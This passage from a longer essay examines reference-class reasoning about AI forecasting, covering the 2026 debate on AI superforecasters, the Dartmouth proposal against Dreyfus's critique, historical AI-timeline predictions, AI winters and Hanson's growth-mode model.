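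The objection is much stronger when no member of the class has the property in question. For instance, no earlier secret project produced something that could itself help with the research, so past cases can't show how that affects a rival's chances of catching up. The critic and the forecaster both have to argue from mechanisms instead, which means taking an inside view. They may end up widening the range or abandoning the class.

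Critics who reject every reference class because AI is unique tend to overlook that this also rules out arguments from precedent. They can't then say that the alarm about AI will fade as earlier alarms did, or that AI will transform the world as earlier technologies did.

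## Sports results as a guide to the limits of AI forecasting

AI systems now forecast elections, wars and prices, and in the summer of 2026 two writers disagreed about how good they could get. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) that the best systems had almost caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, and would be well ahead within a year if the trend held. Daniel Reeves replied in July, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday), that AI would end up only slightly ahead.

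### Reeves's missing premise

Reeves thinks most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. He says a game between two top teams is roughly a coin flip, and even a superintelligence couldn't do much better than giving the top-seeded team about a 60 percent chance of winning. He adds that "it's like that for most things we care about predicting". A footnote limits the claim to the next couple of years.

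Reeves expects AI to become far better than humans at most things. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, as part of their argument that AI is a normal technology. Reeves more or less accepts the prediction but thinks it proves little. He compares it to observing that AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck.

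His evidence is a study of sport and film that he co-wrote in 2010. Written out, the argument runs:

1. In football, baseball and film, prediction markets were only slightly more accurate than simple statistical models.
2. Most events that people care about predicting resemble these in whatever kept the markets' advantage small.
3. So AI systems will be only slightly more accurate than the best human forecasters about most events.

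Reeves names sport and the weather, but he doesn't say why elections or wars belong with them. He seems to have in mind the class of "chaotic events", which is a poor membership rule because applying it to elections requires already knowing whether they are too chaotic to predict, and that is the question in dispute. A neutral rule, such as "events that people bet on", would include both elections and ball games, and we could then check whether they are equally hard to predict. Reeves also uses the gap between markets and models to estimate a different gap, between AI and people.

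### The 2010 study

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so we can read the price as a probability. On the day before the 2008 US presidential election, a contract that paid $1 if Barack Obama won cost $0.92. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) asked how much more accurate such markets are than cheaper methods. They compared them on over 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

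Their crudest football model gave the home team a 58 percent chance in every game, since home teams had won 58 percent of games over 31 years. A better model adjusted this for each team's record in its last 16 games:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) ÷ 2

If a home team had won 12 of its 16 games and the visitors had won 8 of theirs, the home team's estimated chance of winning would be 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ 2, or about 70 percent. For films, the crudest model predicted that every film would earn the opening-weekend average of $8.1 million. The better model used the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before it opened.

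Goel and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and result.

| What they forecast | Crudest model | Better model | Market | Better model's extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final margin in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 3% |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | Too small to show |
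| Films, logarithm of revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 6% |

On the film scale, an error of 0.65 means missing by a factor of about 1.9, and an error of 0.69 by a factor of about 2.0. Opinion polls did well too. In an online football contest, the entrants' average guess came within 1 percent of the market.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Goel (2010) conceded that markets might have a larger advantage in other applications. The assumption in the second line of Reeves's argument therefore remains unsettled.

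### The Brier score and the room for skill

We can compare forecasts about football and geopolitics using a simpler version of the Brier score from the intelligence tournaments. This version counts only one squared gap, (p − x)², so it runs from 0 to 1. The forecast probability is p, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50 percent.

Even a forecaster who knows the true chance p of every event can't expect a perfect score. The expected score is

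p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

This is 0.24 for an event with a true chance of 60 percent, which is hardly better than guessing, and about 0.01 for an event with a true chance of 99 percent. Reeves claims that most interesting questions are like the 60 percent event. If so, no amount of intelligence would help much.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the Brier score is the square of the root mean squared error. The football markets had a root mean squared error of 0.46 on the chance of a home win, which gives a Brier score of 0.21, about 0.04 better than always guessing 50 percent. In baseball the improvement was only about 0.01.

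### Alexander's test of the grouping

Alexander answered in August, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, that sports are unusual because their organisers try to make them unpredictable, whereas governments and armies don't try to keep their contests even. Nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal, and the rules give both sides the same number of players on a symmetrical field.

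He then compared football with Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions are mostly about geopolitics. Its professional forecasters beat a constant guess of 50 percent by about 0.13 Brier points, three times the gain of about 0.04 for football. If every question had equally lopsided odds, a gain of 0.04 would correspond to knowing that the favourite had a 70 percent chance, and 0.13 to knowing that it had about 86 percent. Salmon's homogeneity test would therefore split Reeves's class, and sports results are a poor guide to how predictable world events are.

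But the comparison doesn't show that there is more room to improve on the best humans. If half the questions in a set have certain answers and half depend on a fair coin toss, a good forecaster scores 0 on the first half and 0.25 on the rest, for an average of 0.125. That is about 0.13 better than guessing, yet nobody could improve on it. Skilled people may have gained more on Metaculus because it has more easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

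Goel and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about evenly matched teams. They repeated the football analysis on the 37 percent of games in which a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 games played one that had lost at least 9. The crudest model's error rose from 14.5 points to 15.1. The two markets had errors of 13.0 and 13.2, and the better model had an error of 13.5, so the markets' advantage over the better model was still only 2 to 4 percent. This supports Reeves's view, because if the advantage had been small only because the teams were equal, it should have grown in these games. Alexander reports the result but isn't persuaded by it.

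The check is fairly mild, however, because some games it counts as lopsided are close to even. A game between a visiting team with nine wins and a home team with seven counts as lopsided, but the better model gives the home team about a 52 percent chance of winning (0.58 + (0.4375 − 0.5625) ÷ 2).

The films are better evidence for Reeves because studios don't try to make their takings uncertain, which is why Goel and colleagues included them. Film revenue was also quite predictable, since the better model cut the crudest model's error by almost two thirds. Yet the market added very little. This suggests replacing the second premise, about coin flips, with a stronger one, that a few obvious facts capture most of what anyone can predict, even where a lot is predictable. But cinemas give more screens to films they expect to sell, so the "simple" model already contains the forecasts of people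 in the business, which weakens this evidence.

Alexander also disputes that the advantage was small. The better football model's error was 0.8 points lower than the crudest model's, and the market's was another 0.4 points lower. (He calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.) The market's gain was therefore half the gain from accounting for which teams were playing and how good they were. Both descriptions are accurate, but Reeves compares the market's gain with the error that remains, much of which may be unavoidable, while Alexander compares it with the earlier gain. Neither comparison shows how much of the remaining error a better forecaster could remove.

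### Alexander's three comparison points

Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70 percent. To estimate how far, he uses a scale based on Metaculus scores, on which random guessing gets −20, an average person 0, professional forecasters 35 and perfect foresight 100. The figures are approximate, and he says he guessed some of them with help from AI. He then asks at what score AI would stop improving if its lead over the best humans equalled some earlier lead. The last column of the table gives the average probability that an AI at that limit would assign to an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50 percent.

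| Earlier lead | Limit for AI | AI's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess computers over human champions | 85 | 62% |

Each row is an outside view with a stated reference class, which makes it easier to criticise than Reeves's remark about most things. But each class has only one member, so the range from 56 to 85 depends on which examples Alexander chose and isn't a margin of error.

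For the first row, he draws on the study whose relevance to geopolitics he has just questioned. He uses it as a cautious case, but how much markets outperformed simple models in 2010 has no clear connection with how much an ideal forecaster would outperform today's professionals.

Samotsvety is the closest match because its lead was in forecasting. The estimate depends heavily on how good the team is. Alexander takes the team's score of 50 from its own track record, which he calls something of an advertisement. Adding the team's 15-point lead over the professionals gives 65. One reviewer of his draft thought a score of 40 was more realistic in messy conditions, which would reduce the lead to 5 points and the estimate to 45. The chess estimate would also fall, because it multiplies this lead by three.

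Chess is the weakest comparison because it has no hidden information and no dice. A perfect player's error could in principle be zero, while a perfect forecaster of coin flips would still have an error of 0.25. This difference directly affects the outcome, and it is the one Reeves's argument is about. Some of Alexander's draft readers raised a different objection, that computers can practise chess by playing themselves millions of times. He answered it by saying that he was asking only how close top humans come to the best possible play, and he put them about three pawns short of it.

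All three rows also assume that AI gains a substantial lead. A critic would want to add a field where forecasters run into a limit, such as weather. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because of chaos in the atmosphere. Alexander presents his estimates tentatively and says the true figure could be totally different if AI isn't like past technologies.

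Putting numbers on the limits shows that Alexander and Reeves may disagree less than they seem to. Reeves allows that AI will become "slightly superhuman" but never says how much that is. Moving a forecast from 50 to 54 percent might qualify, and Alexander finds even that exciting.

### AI systems against human forecasters

Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap was far too small to tell from chance (p = 0.935). Four professionals still beat every individual bot.

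Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to all. In July, forecasters on the site put the chance that a bot would win the summer cup at 15 percent. A bot won it in September, and other bots came second and fifth. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months.

The third comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between the older and newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells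 superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself lists the old baseline as a caveat and plans a new round with human forecasters.

These results make it hard to maintain that AI forecasters are still far behind. They are much weaker evidence about a ceiling, because a system that has just reached the human level looks the same whether it is about to stop there or keep improving. The change from spring to summer was too small to distinguish a plateau from slow progress. In July Alexander put the best systems at about 31 on his scale and their progress at 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would need more than two years to reach even his lowest limit of 56, and the period covered by Reeves's claim would be over by then. A stall near 35 would show up sooner and would favour Reeves, though it could also mean that developers had run out of good methods.

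*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by 11 August with the market prices they had been shown. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for multiple tests. The prices may be close to the limit of what anyone can know, or the forecasters may be copying them. Good Judgment points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and a system that copies the market can't beat it, whatever the true limit. There is also some evidence that prices leave room for improvement, since one bot developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. But this is one of the biggest winners in the site's history, and so weak evidence about forecasters in general.

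A better sign of room for improvement would be errors that keep going in the same direction, as they did with Flyvbjerg's railway budgets, because random errors would go in both directions. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, he says, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous open problems in mathematics) that year. If he is right, at least one subject that people care about is more predictable than the best forecasts have made it look. Some experts reply that these misses may be a single mistake about the pace of AI, repeated across related questions, and that the errors may even out in later years.

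## The opposite forecasts of the Dartmouth organisers and Hubert Dreyfus

In August 1955 four American researchers proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, the event usually credited with introducing the term "artificial intelligence". They expected quick progress. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus forecast that the field would stall. The organisers seem to have based their forecast on problems they had already solved, while Dreyfus based his on projects that had disappointed their backers.

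### The Dartmouth proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted ten people to spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in a summer. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

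That promise is more modest than its reputation, because one advance on one problem would have fulfilled it. The paragraph on hardware is bolder. In it, the organisers concede that existing computers may be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they say the major obstacle is our inability to write good enough programs. The IBM 701, which one of the four had helped to design, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who expected intelligence from such machines was also assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted.

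The four had good reasons for confidence. Claude Shannon had created information theory and applied logic to the design of switching circuits. Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this record of success served as an unstated reference class. The organisers were used to taking a complicated problem, making a simple model of it and getting a useful theory or a working machine. Written out, the argument runs:

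1. Communication, circuits and calculation yielded to simple formal models.
2. Language and abstraction resemble them in whatever made those models work.
3. So language and abstraction will yield to formal models too.

Armstrong and colleagues call this reconstruction somewhat subjective and say they are not claiming that the four actually thought this way. The proposal gives the reading some support, because the four speculate in it that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, which would make language rather like logic. But they add that nobody had stated this idea precisely or worked out any examples.

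Clearer evidence comes from a few years later, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that they had devised their theorem-proving program in order to learn how to solve difficult problems, such as proving theorems, discovering scientific laws, playing chess and understanding English prose. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the sentence as an example of researchers failing to distinguish between different kinds of task.

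### What is hard for people and what is hard for machines

In 1955 computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, while almost anyone can follow a conversation. If what is hard for people is also hard for machines, a computer that can do the mathematics should soon be able to follow a conversation too. Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers assumed that the same tasks are hard for both, and that nobody at the time had much reason to doubt it. Researchers later found that the order of difficulty is often reversed for machines. Formal reasoning needs little computation, while seeing and moving need a great deal. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the same Hans Moravec who compared AI with insects.

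The organisers' earlier problems were solvable because someone could write down all the rules. An engineer, for example, can specify a switching circuit completely. But a listener who hears "I took the cake off the plate and ate it" works out that the speaker didn't eat the plate from knowledge of cakes and plates that no grammar book contains. Anyone applying Salmon's test should therefore have checked whether a problem had explicit rules, though in 1955 there had been too few attempts at informal tasks to show a different base rate.

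A forecaster at the time could instead have used a different reference class, the complications that philosophers had spent centuries pointing out in the human mind. Armstrong and colleagues also note that formal models may have succeeded only because people had tried the easiest problems first. They still judge the Dartmouth forecast reasonable for its time, and say the organisers mainly needed more humility about which parts would prove hard.

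### Dreyfus's list of stalled projects

Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, wrote his paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He divided the field into four areas and argued that in each one, researchers had a dramatic early success and made large claims, then ran into unexpected difficulties and disappointment.

| Area | Early success | Forecast | Result by 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
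| Games | A program played legal chess on a small board in 1956 | In 1957, a computer chess champion within ten years | A ten-year-old novice had beaten one of the best-known programs |
| Problem solving | A program proved 38 of 52 logic theorems in 1957 | In 1960, interesting theorems in number theory within three years | The deadline had passed without them |
| Translation | A mechanical dictionary in 1954 | A working system "just around the corner" | $16 million spent, and programs still couldn't choose the right word from context |
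| Pattern recognition | None comparable | In 1957, a device that reads a page at a glance in about two years | No versatile reader in sight |

This class is better than those in most forecasts about AI, because a critic can check each row. The last row doesn't fit, because pattern recognition had no simple early successes, as Dreyfus admits. He also says that progress in the other three areas depends on pattern recognition. If so, the four stalls may have had one cause, and they are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft reply by the mathematician Seymour Papert, disputes Dreyfus's portrayal of Simon, including the suggestion that Simon had hidden the difficulties with chess.

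Even so, the list gave good grounds for expecting trouble, and trouble soon came. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, writes that an advisory committee reported in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text and none was about to. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. According to the histories he read, most AI researchers had realised by the early to mid-1970s how hard human-level AI would be.

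### The comparison with alchemy

Dreyfus also made a much stronger claim, that digital computers were close to a permanent limit. He wrote that "the boundary is near" and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines until they had an entirely different, non-digital sort of machine.

The stalls in Dreyfus's four areas can't show that AI had reached its limit, because a field about to recover would look the same. He argued for that stronger claim by comparing AI to alchemy. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, so they kept trying to turn lead into gold for several hundred years, although no chemical process can do it. Dreyfus made the same point with an imaginary man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

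Alchemy is a single precedent, and the argument holds only if AI resembles it in what made its goal unreachable, not merely in having early successes followed by failures. Dreyfus's own paper mentions a counterexample, flight to the moon, which he says had been science fiction about five years earlier and was now a project well under way. A forecaster who grouped AI with other ambitious engineering projects would have been more hopeful.

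Dreyfus knew he needed more than an analogy, so he added an inside view, arguing that people process information in ways that digital computers can't copy. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking the pieces one by one, because the rest of the board influences where the player looks. People also tolerate ambiguity and tell what is essential in a problem. He sorted intelligent activities by how much they depend on these abilities.

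| Type of activity | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Good |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go | Slight |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translation in context, recognising distorted patterns | None |

Dreyfus said that AI researchers had succeeded in the two promising areas and wrongly expected to succeed in the other two. This was a good criticism, and close to the one Armstrong and colleagues later made of the Dartmouth proposal. But Dreyfus made a similar mistake when he inferred from about ten years of failure that no digital computer would ever succeed at the non-formal tasks.

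### Dreyfus's limit in 2026

By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues noted, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues rely on wordplay. In *Alchemy and AI*, a lecture on Dreyfus's paper, Wollowski (2024) concluded that neural networks outperform people in all four stalled areas except problem solving. Since then AI systems have become much better at mathematics and programming, which weakens that exception.

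Chatbots in 2026 answer riddles and translate with attention to context, two tasks that Dreyfus classed as hopeless. Forecasting elections and wars belongs in the same category, because nobody can list in advance which facts will matter, and the best systems now do it about as well as superforecasters. These systems all run on digital computers, so Dreyfus's forecast about what such machines could do was wrong, whether or not they understand what they are doing.

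Dreyfus's defenders can say he was right about programs made of hand-written rules. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later described two schools of AI, one that used logic and treated problem solving as the model of intelligence, and one that used statistics and treated learning as the model. Today's systems descend from the second school and learn from examples, which is also how Dreyfus thought people learn non-formal skills.

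The narrower claim has held up much better, but it isn't what Dreyfus wrote in 1965. He had looked at a pattern-recognition program that generated and evaluated its own features, and dismissed machine recognition in general as rigid enumeration. The Dartmouth organisers were far too optimistic about the timing, but the third topic on their list was "neuron nets", the approach that eventually produced machines able to use language.

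### Ninety-five dated predictions

The Dartmouth organisers and Dreyfus are two famous cases, and a larger sample should be better evidence about AI forecasts. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

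The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Predictions of 16 to 25 years ahead were the most common, making up 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the other 33. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory fit the data poorly.

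Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts did no better than anyone else, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. The column they used recorded how each forecaster reached a date, and "expert authority" meant relying on an expert's intuition without giving further reasons. The "experts" therefore included a magazine journalist, Brad Darrach, while the "non-experts" included the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Five people, Moravec among them, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error.

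Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by profession. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, 54 percent of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among people outside AI and futurism. The groups are small, but most still favour a date about twenty years off, and the claim that expertise makes no difference no longer holds.

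AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, which has 65 predictions after the removal of duplicates and other doubtful entries. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who chose to make public predictions also tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Anyone who judges the field by its public predictions will therefore think it was more optimistic than it was.

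### "AI predictions have always failed"

In the 2012 data, 15 of the 95 predictions of human-level AI had failed, and the dates given in the other 80 hadn't yet arrived. The median date in the original data was 2030, so at least half of the predicted dates are still in the future in 2026. The data therefore don't support sceptics when they dismiss a new forecast, as they often do, by saying that all the earlier ones were wrong.

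Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction that it will arrive by a certain year fails when that year passes, whether human-level AI is still one year away or five hundred. The perfect record of failure therefore shows that the forecasters were too early, but it is very weak evidence about how much longer human-level AI will take.

Failed predictions are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, six of these nine predictions have failed. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that failed predictions looked much like the whole set, and inferred that recent ones probably contained the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses an example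 like this one to show that the inference is mistaken. Since failed predictions should have shorter timelines than average, a close match suggests that the newer predictions differ from the older ones.

Some evidence supports the sceptics. All six predictions made before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the median of 30 years, which had less than a 2 percent probability of happening by chance. Predictions made before and after 2000 also cover a similar range of years ahead, which is a little odd if forecasters were learning from the years that passed. AI Impacts treats this as only weak evidence against current methods, because a sensible forecaster can also keep moving a predicted date later.

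Some of the famous failed forecasts are less impressive than they sound. In 1970 Darrach, the journalist in the "expert" group, quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found several plain errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27 percent expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42 percent thought they would take more than fifty.

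The class also leaves out predictions that AI would be slow or would never work. Dreyfus's limit should be counted among the failures, and there are newer examples. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares when AI reached various milestones with when it was forecast to reach them. AI could write simple Python programs in 2021, five years earlier than forecast, but it had not learned to fold laundry as well as the best humans, which was forecast for about 2021. Planned Obsolescence reports that most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. Over shorter periods, the direction of error is less clear. *takeaways from the metaculus ai progress tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

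Believers in fast progress can also choose a convenient class. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls acquaintances who staked their careers on AI when he thought it a bad bet, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Matthews asks what he should learn from having been wrong. Their success is evidence that dismissing AI was a mistake, but he would be less likely to remember people whose similar bets failed. A fair class would contain every forecast made at a given time, including the cautious ones. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that people often state long-range forecasts too vaguely to score, which makes such a class hard to assemble.

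### AI winters and the present boom

Dreyfus's pattern now appears mostly in the claim that the current boom will end as earlier ones did. Some people who say this are thinking of the booms that ended in "AI winters", when funding and interest fell, and others are thinking of investment bubbles such as the one in internet shares around 2000. These are different reference classes with different outcomes. Internet shares crashed, but the internet kept improving and spreading, so a forecast that investors will lose money does not imply that the technology will stall.

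The first winter had several causes. Besides the cancelled translation projects, Muehlhauser's sources mention a 1969 book by Minsky and Papert that proved limits on simple neural networks, after which money for neural-network research almost disappeared. In 1973 the Lighthill report led the British government to stop supporting AI research at all but two universities. Around the same time, the American military research agency DARPA cut its AI funding after Congress had told it to favour work with a military purpose. Historians disagree about whether this was a winter for the whole field. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

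The boom of the 1980s was in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. By 1986 one such program was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, and nearly every large American company had its own AI group. Nilsson says that excitement peaked in the mid-1980s. Many companies then found that the systems were costly to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover.

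A forecaster who expects a third winter is therefore relying on two cases, one of them disputed. With only two cases, the multiplier t in the formula for widening a forecast rises to 12.7, which usually makes the range too wide to be useful. The forecaster has to argue from the causes of the winters instead.

Several causes of the 1970s funding cuts are absent today. At the time, a few government agencies paid for most of the research, so one critical report could do great damage. AI companies now have large and growing revenues as well as private investors. AI's capabilities are also different. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that the methods behind the "simple demonstrations" of the early 1970s failed on larger problems. AI systems have now almost caught up with professional forecasters on Metaculus's questions about real events.

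The case for a crash draws more on the 1980s. Expert systems saved their owners real money and the boom still ended, so revenue alone doesn't prevent a crash. Revenue has to be high enough relative to spending, and AI companies are spending enormous sums on data centres. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, and earns $5 billion in the first year after running costs. If those earnings double every year, they total $155 billion over the five years and the investment pays off. If they grow by 20 percent a year, they total about $37 billion, and the company loses most of its investment even though its earnings rose every year.

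Which of these happens depends partly on whether the systems keep improving, and the latest Metaculus scores don't settle that. If progress stalls, the explanation would have to differ from the one Dreyfus gave, because AI now succeeds at many of the informal tasks he thought would stop it.

A new AI winter would not show that the methods had reached their limit either. Neural networks lost nearly all their research funding after 1969, yet today's leading AI systems are built on them.

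## Past accelerations as a guide to the next one

People who expect a third AI winter draw on about fifty years of history. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, draws on two million years and forecasts nearly the opposite, a sudden acceleration after which the world economy could double every week or two. The inventor Ray Kurzweil begins his list of accelerations with the Big Bang. Both men say which past changes they have grouped, so their reference classes are easier to inspect than most, but they say less about why those changes belong together.

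### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled total world output since two million BC. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so he used estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population estimates. Population is a reasonable guide to output for most of history, because people lived near subsistence and extra output mostly fed more people. Hanson replaced De Long's earliest figures with newer ones based on genetic evidence, which put humanity at about 10,000 people two million years ago.

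He then described the 54 resulting data points as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes. The table shows his preferred version. The last column is each doubling time divided by the next one.

| Growth mode | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | World output | 224,000 years | 152 times |
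| Farming | World output | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | World output | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The forecast takes one more division. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. If the next mode is 246 times faster, output will double every 1.3 weeks, and if it is 144 times faster, every 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows 67-million-fold in a year. Written out, the argument runs:

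1. Each past transition made growth between 144 and 246 times faster.
2. The next transition will resemble them in whatever set the size of the jump.
3. So after the next transition, output will double every week or two.

Hanson offers a partial explanation for the second line. A new way of growing may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or a bigger economy may give people more chances to discover one. Either idea could explain why each mode ended after a similar number of doublings, but not why the jumps in speed should be similar.

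Even the number of doublings is a poor guide to when the next growth mode will arrive. By Hanson's count, output doubled about nine times under hunting, between seven and eight times under farming, and more than nine times so far under industry. The hunting and farming counts would have put the next mode in 1976 or 1996. The largest brains doubled in size 16 times, which would put it in 2072, and a different way of counting gives dates between 2067 and 2120.

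Hanson makes all this conditional on another transition being possible. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. His 2008 article for general readers, *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, opens by stating flatly that he expects one. He complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that this opening was a bit too bold and that his last draft had said "may".

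### What two or three transitions can support

In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson calls the jumps in growth "remarkably consistent", and in the same passage he says we can count their causes on the fingers of one hand. World output has had only two jumps, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. If we put the logarithms of their sizes, 246 and 144, into the formula for widening a forecast, the 95 percent range for the next doubling time runs from under an hour to about twelve years. At the upper end, the economy would grow barely faster than it does today.

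Adding the jump from brains to hunting narrows the range to between three days and eight weeks. Most of the forecast's precision therefore comes from comparing the size of animals' brains with the output of hunters, which Hanson says aren't directly comparable. He includes brains because a human economy could not begin until there was an animal with hands and a large enough brain. That is a reason to think brains mattered, but not that their growth rate measures the same thing as the growth rate of hunters' output.

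The forecast also depends on how the model joins one mode to the next. Hanson combined an old mode that produces x with a new mode that produces y as

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two modes add up. A larger a makes the switch between them sharper, and an a near 0 makes it very gradual. His best fit has a = 2.4 for the change to farming and a = 0.094 for the change to industry. According to the model, the world in 2000 was therefore still partway through a slow transition to industry, which is why the economy was doubling about every 15 years rather than every 6.3 years, the doubling time for industry in the table.

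Hanson also tried a simple sum of four modes. This fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but it needed an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to match to any real change in the economy. The last two jumps shrank to about 15-fold and 4-fold, and the estimate for the next doubling time ranged from 18 days to 4 years. Hanson (1998) had given a similar range, from one month to four years, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*.

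He checked both models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years. World output grew 37-fold. Simple addition, which allows for a fairly slow next mode, came closer with a prediction of 35-fold growth, while the model he prefers predicted 22-fold. Growth since then hasn't matched his preferred model either. It implies growth of about 5.7 percent a year by 2020, but in most years of the 2010s output grew between 3 and 4 percent. These comparisons don't test whether either model can predict a new mode, since the industrial transition was well under way by 1900.

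Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum uses the observed doubling time of 15 years. He writes that growth sped up between 60 and 250 times in past transitions, so the economy would soon double in a week to a month. His figures imply longer doubling times, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

Hanson's growth model relies most heavily on its weakest data. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, he concedes that figures for animals, foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* judges De Long's series plausible and finds that its own conclusions don't seem sensitive to the population estimates from before 10,000 BC. But Hanson's hunting mode lies almost entirely before that date, and he has only two estimates for it.

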